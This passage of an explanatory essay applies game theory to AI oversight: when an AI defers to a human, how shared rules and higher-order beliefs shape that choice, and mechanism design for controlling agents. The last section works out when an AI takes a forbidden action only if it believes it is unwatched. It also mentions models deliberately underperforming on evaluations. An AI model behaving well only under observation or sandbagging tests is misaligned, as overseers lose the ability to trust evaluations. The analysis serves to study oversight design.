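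Now suppose the human sees the full version number. They still refuse on 1.0 but approve on 1.1, because the possible gain of 3 with code B outweighs the possible loss of 2 with code A. This helps with code B but lowers the value of waiting with code A to (−2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, so the AI runs code A without waiting. The pair's average payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI waits half as often as before.

Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an AI fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the AI can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases.

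Letting the AI send messages to the human could remove the conflict. If the AI has a separate message for each of its possible observations, it can tell the human everything it has seen, and it always waits in at least one optimal pair of policies. Two messages are enough in the File Deletion Game. But Garber and colleagues argue that a channel with too few messages can reduce deference. In their example, the AI has three possible observations and always waits when it cannot communicate. With two messages, it waits after two of the observations, using the messages to tell the human which of the two it made, and acts without waiting after the third.

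The payoffs in the example produce a tie, because the AI does equally well if it always waits and uses one message for two of its observations. Slightly raising one payoff for acting after the third observation breaks the tie, so the conclusion holds.

In an optimal pair, the human can learn from the fact that the AI asked. Real overseers may not do this, so Garber and colleagues also study a human who decides as if the AI had not made a choice, which resembles a low level of truncated reasoning. With such a human, better information can still reduce deference. It can also reduce the pair's payoff, which never happens with optimal pairs. This is because the information may improve the human's decisions across all cases but worsen them in the cases where the AI asks.

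### When the AI is unsure what the human has seen

In the original File Deletion Game, the AI is certain that the human has not seen the code. In the following calculation, which extends Garber and colleagues' paper, the AI instead assigns probability q to the human having seen the type of code as well as the version.

If the AI has legacy code, running it is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The value of waiting depends on the human:

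- A human who has seen the code approves on version 1.0 and refuses on 2.0, which is worth 3/2 = 1.5.
- A human who has not seen the code refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, which is worth −1/2 = −0.5.

Waiting is therefore worth 1.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = 2q − 0.5, which is at least 1 only if q is at least 3/4.

| q | Running legacy code | Waiting | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Run |
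| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Run |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 | Wait |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Wait |

The threshold is high because mistakenly asking a human who hasn't seen the code loses 1.5 points compared with running it, while mistakenly bypassing a human who has seen it loses only 0.5.

The AI's first-order belief is the same in every row. It is certain that the code is legacy code and thinks the two versions are equally likely. A designer who records only what the AI believes about the files and the computer must therefore make the same prediction for every q, which will be wrong for some values of q. Recording the second-order belief q as well is enough to predict the AI's choice. For this prediction, a game-specific label only needs to show whether q is above or below 3/4.

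Third-order beliefs don't affect the human's decision as long as the human doesn't treat a request as a sign of legacy code. A human who has seen the code decides from the code and the version alone. One who hasn't seen it refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0 whenever they assign probability above 3/8 to modern code. That probability starts at 1/2, and a request can't lower it if the human expects the AI to ask at least as often about modern code as about legacy code.

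A different convention could change this. Suppose q is 0 and the human assumes every request is about legacy code, so they approve on 1.0 and refuse on 2.0. The AI's best reply is to ask only about legacy code, so this is also an equilibrium, although the pair earns only 0.75. It disappears when q is above 1/2 and the human knows this. Asking about modern code is then worth at least 2.5q − 2.5(1 − q), which is positive, while running it without asking is worth 0. The AI therefore asks about modern code however an uninformed human might respond, and the human can't assume that every request is about legacy code.

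Informing the overseer is not enough to make the AI defer. If a designer adds the type of code to the approval screen but the AI still thinks q is 0.5, the AI will continue to run legacy code without asking, so the designer also has to let the AI know what the screen shows. The reverse error is worse. If the AI thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the human has seen the code but the screen failed to load, the AI waits, and the pair loses half a point on average instead of gaining 1.

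Garber and colleagues' results cover the case where q is 1. They show that if the AI can deduce from its own observation that the human knows this observation, the AI waits in at least one optimal policy pair. A language model may not form such a belief reliably, since language models make errors even on second-order questions in story tests.

### What common knowledge of the game hides

Garber and colleagues assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge. Because they look for optimal pairs of policies, the human's policy must also fit the AI's rule for asking. A real overseer may know the possible payoffs and still not know what a request from the AI means.

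*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a later model of repeated oversight, also leaves this question out. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can correct the AI only if the AI asks and the human has chosen to oversee. Neither side has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. The AI knows whether its proposed action is good, and the human knows how much they value each outcome.

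Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf. The rack is unsafe with probability 0.3, and only the robot's sensors can detect this. For an operator who cares about accidents, the grasp is worth 430 points if the rack is sound and −840 if it is unsafe. The robot assigns probability 0.5 to having such an operator. The other possible operator never wants to stop the grasp. Asking loses 100 points, and overseeing loses none.

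Suppose the rack is unsafe and the operator cares about accidents. The decision depends on what the operator makes of a request:

| Operator's view of a request | Probability that the rack is unsafe | Expected value of the grasp | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries no information | 0.3 | 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 | Allow |
| The robot asks only if the rack is unsafe | 1 | −840 | Stop |

In the first case, the robot expects the operator to allow the grasp, so asking would waste 100 points. The robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack probably falls. In the second case, asking about an unsafe rack gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 points over going ahead. Since the rack is unsafe 30% of the time, the shared rule gains 96 points on average.

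More generally, when operator and robot share the rule, the robot should ask about an unsafe rack if it assigns probability above 100/840, or about 0.12, to the operator caring about accidents. The prior probability of an unsafe rack doesn't affect this threshold, because the request reveals the danger. If the operator ignores requests, the operator stops the grasp only if that prior is also above 430/1270, or about 0.34. When the probability that the operator cares is above 0.12 and the prior probability of an unsafe rack is at most 0.34, the robot knows about avoidable harm and lets it happen. Tong calls this region a "slab" of avoidable harm.

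The operator's prior beliefs about the rack and the robot's sensor readings are the same in both rows of the table. The rows differ in whether the operator knows the robot's rule and whether the robot knows that the operator knows it. A type space that lists only racks and preferences omits this difference, and a designer who assumes common knowledge of the protocol will predict the result in the second row.

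Tong compares only these two extremes, but the same payoffs also settle the cases between them. If the robot assigns probability r to the operator understanding the rule, asking about an unsafe rack gains an average of 420r − 100 points, so asking is worthwhile when r is above about 0.24. The robot needs much less confidence than the AI in the File Deletion Game, because a request that the operator misunderstands loses only 100 points, and one that works can prevent a loss of 840.

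Repeated interaction can also solve the problem. If the robot keeps working with an unsafe rack, the operator soon learns about the danger, but usually only after an accident. Each grasp has a 90% chance of toppling the stack or dropping the item, which never happens with a sound rack. The robot can instead ask, even though the operator will allow the grasp this time. Tong shows that this is better than never asking if the operator takes the request into account from the next round on and the robot thinks it sufficiently likely that the operator cares about accidents. The required probability rises from 0.12 to 0.13 if each round's payoffs count for 90% as much as the previous round's. This solution assumes that the operator eventually understands why the robot asked. Tong leaves open whether it is better than learning from accidents.

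Training can establish a shared rule in advance. Overman and Bayati trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and to oversee at risky points, and safety violations fell. But a person who replaces the second model has not had that training and may interpret the agent's requests differently.

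### Rules that work whatever the agents believe

A designer can also choose rules whose success doesn't depend on higher-order beliefs. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders who know what the item is worth to them do best by bidding that amount, whatever they think the others believe. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's "Robust Mechanism Design" (2005) studies rules that don't depend on the fine details of such beliefs.

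The File Deletion Game allows a similar comparison. Suppose the designer fixes the AI's rule in advance but doesn't know whether the human will have seen the code.

| Rule for the AI | Average if the human has not seen the code | Average if the human has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 1 | 2 |
| Run legacy code unasked, wait with modern code | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Always wait and state the type of code in the request | 2 | 2 |

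Of the first two rules, the one with the better guarantee gives the human less control. The third rule removes this conflict by sending the human the missing fact along with the request. It works only if the human reads the message, so an AI that chooses for itself would again need a belief about whether the human reads it. But the designer can check whether a message appears on a screen more easily than what an AI believes about the human.

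*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules for agents with private information, to AI agents. An agent's type includes the actions it can take, its preferences, and its beliefs of every order about the state and the other agents' types. The types form a universal type space, and the agents need not share a common prior. In the model, an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks.

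Bergemann and colleagues treat this space as a benchmark, arguing that simplicity and robustness for AI agents are best understood by comparison with the full space. They accept that current AI agents may lack sophisticated higher-order beliefs, but expect that future ones might reason strategically better than people. They also want rules that don't depend on the details of those beliefs.

One of their mechanisms shows why robustness matters. Two agents each have a high or a low type. In state 1 both are high, and in state 0 exactly one is. The states are equally likely, and in state 0 each agent is equally likely to be the low one. A high type therefore assigns probability 2/3 to the other being high, while a low type is certain of it. The designer can't observe the types, so each agent reports its own and receives a score that depends on both reports:

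| Agent's report | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, a high type expects 5/9 from reporting "high" and 1/3 from reporting "low". A low type expects 7/9 from reporting "high" and 1 from reporting "low", so both types do best by telling the truth. Further rewards cancel the agents' own preferences over actions and rule out disobedience.

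The scores work because the designer knows what each type believes. Suppose instead that a high type assigns probability x to the other agent being high. Reporting "high" is then worth 1/9 + 2x/3, and reporting "low" is worth 2x − 1, so the agent tells the truth only if x is below 5/6. If training has made it 90% sure that the other agent is high, it will report "low", and the designer will draw the wrong conclusion about the state. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this dependence on the designer's knowledge of beliefs might motivate more robust mechanisms.

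Another of their mechanisms does not depend on beliefs about other agents' beliefs. A weak AI monitors a stronger one that sees the correct value but prefers a value that is higher by a bias b. An unbiased monitor that knows b can subtract 2b points for each unit of the value the stronger AI chooses. The stronger AI's best choice is then the correct value, whatever it thinks the monitor believes. The mechanism still depends on the monitor's first-order belief about the bias. If the bias is 0.3 and the monitor thinks it is 0.2, the stronger AI will choose a value that is 0.1 too high.

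### Beliefs about being tested

Overseers often judge an AI by how it behaves in tests, so its behaviour may depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. To predict how a model will behave in real use, a designer needs to know which beliefs produced its behaviour in tests, as well as the behaviour itself.

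If the possible states are "test" and "real use", the probability an AI assigns to being in a test is a first-order belief. Asking a model whether its current task is an evaluation measures this belief, and comparing its answers with the truth measures the belief's accuracy. Asking whether a transcript of someone else's conversation comes from a test also measures a first-order belief, but not about the model's own situation.

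The evaluators' belief about whether the model has noticed the test is second-order, so the model's belief about that belief is third-order.

Both orders can matter, as in this simple example, which doesn't assume that the AI and the human want the same thing. Suppose a forbidden action gains an AI 1 point if nobody is watching and loses it 4 if somebody is. Overseers always watch tests. If they never watch real use, an AI that assigns probability p to being in a test expects (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p from the action, so it behaves well if p is above 1/5. Good behaviour in a test would show only that p was high enough for those payoffs, and the same AI might have misbehaved if the penalty had been smaller.

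Now suppose the AI can always tell tests from real use. Overseers will also watch real use if they suspect this, but not otherwise. In real use, the AI assigns probability r to the overseers suspecting that it can tell the difference, so the forbidden action is worth 1 − 5r. Two AIs with r equal to 0.1 and 0.4 would give identical answers when asked whether they are being tested, and both would behave well in every test. In real use, only the first would take the forbidden action.
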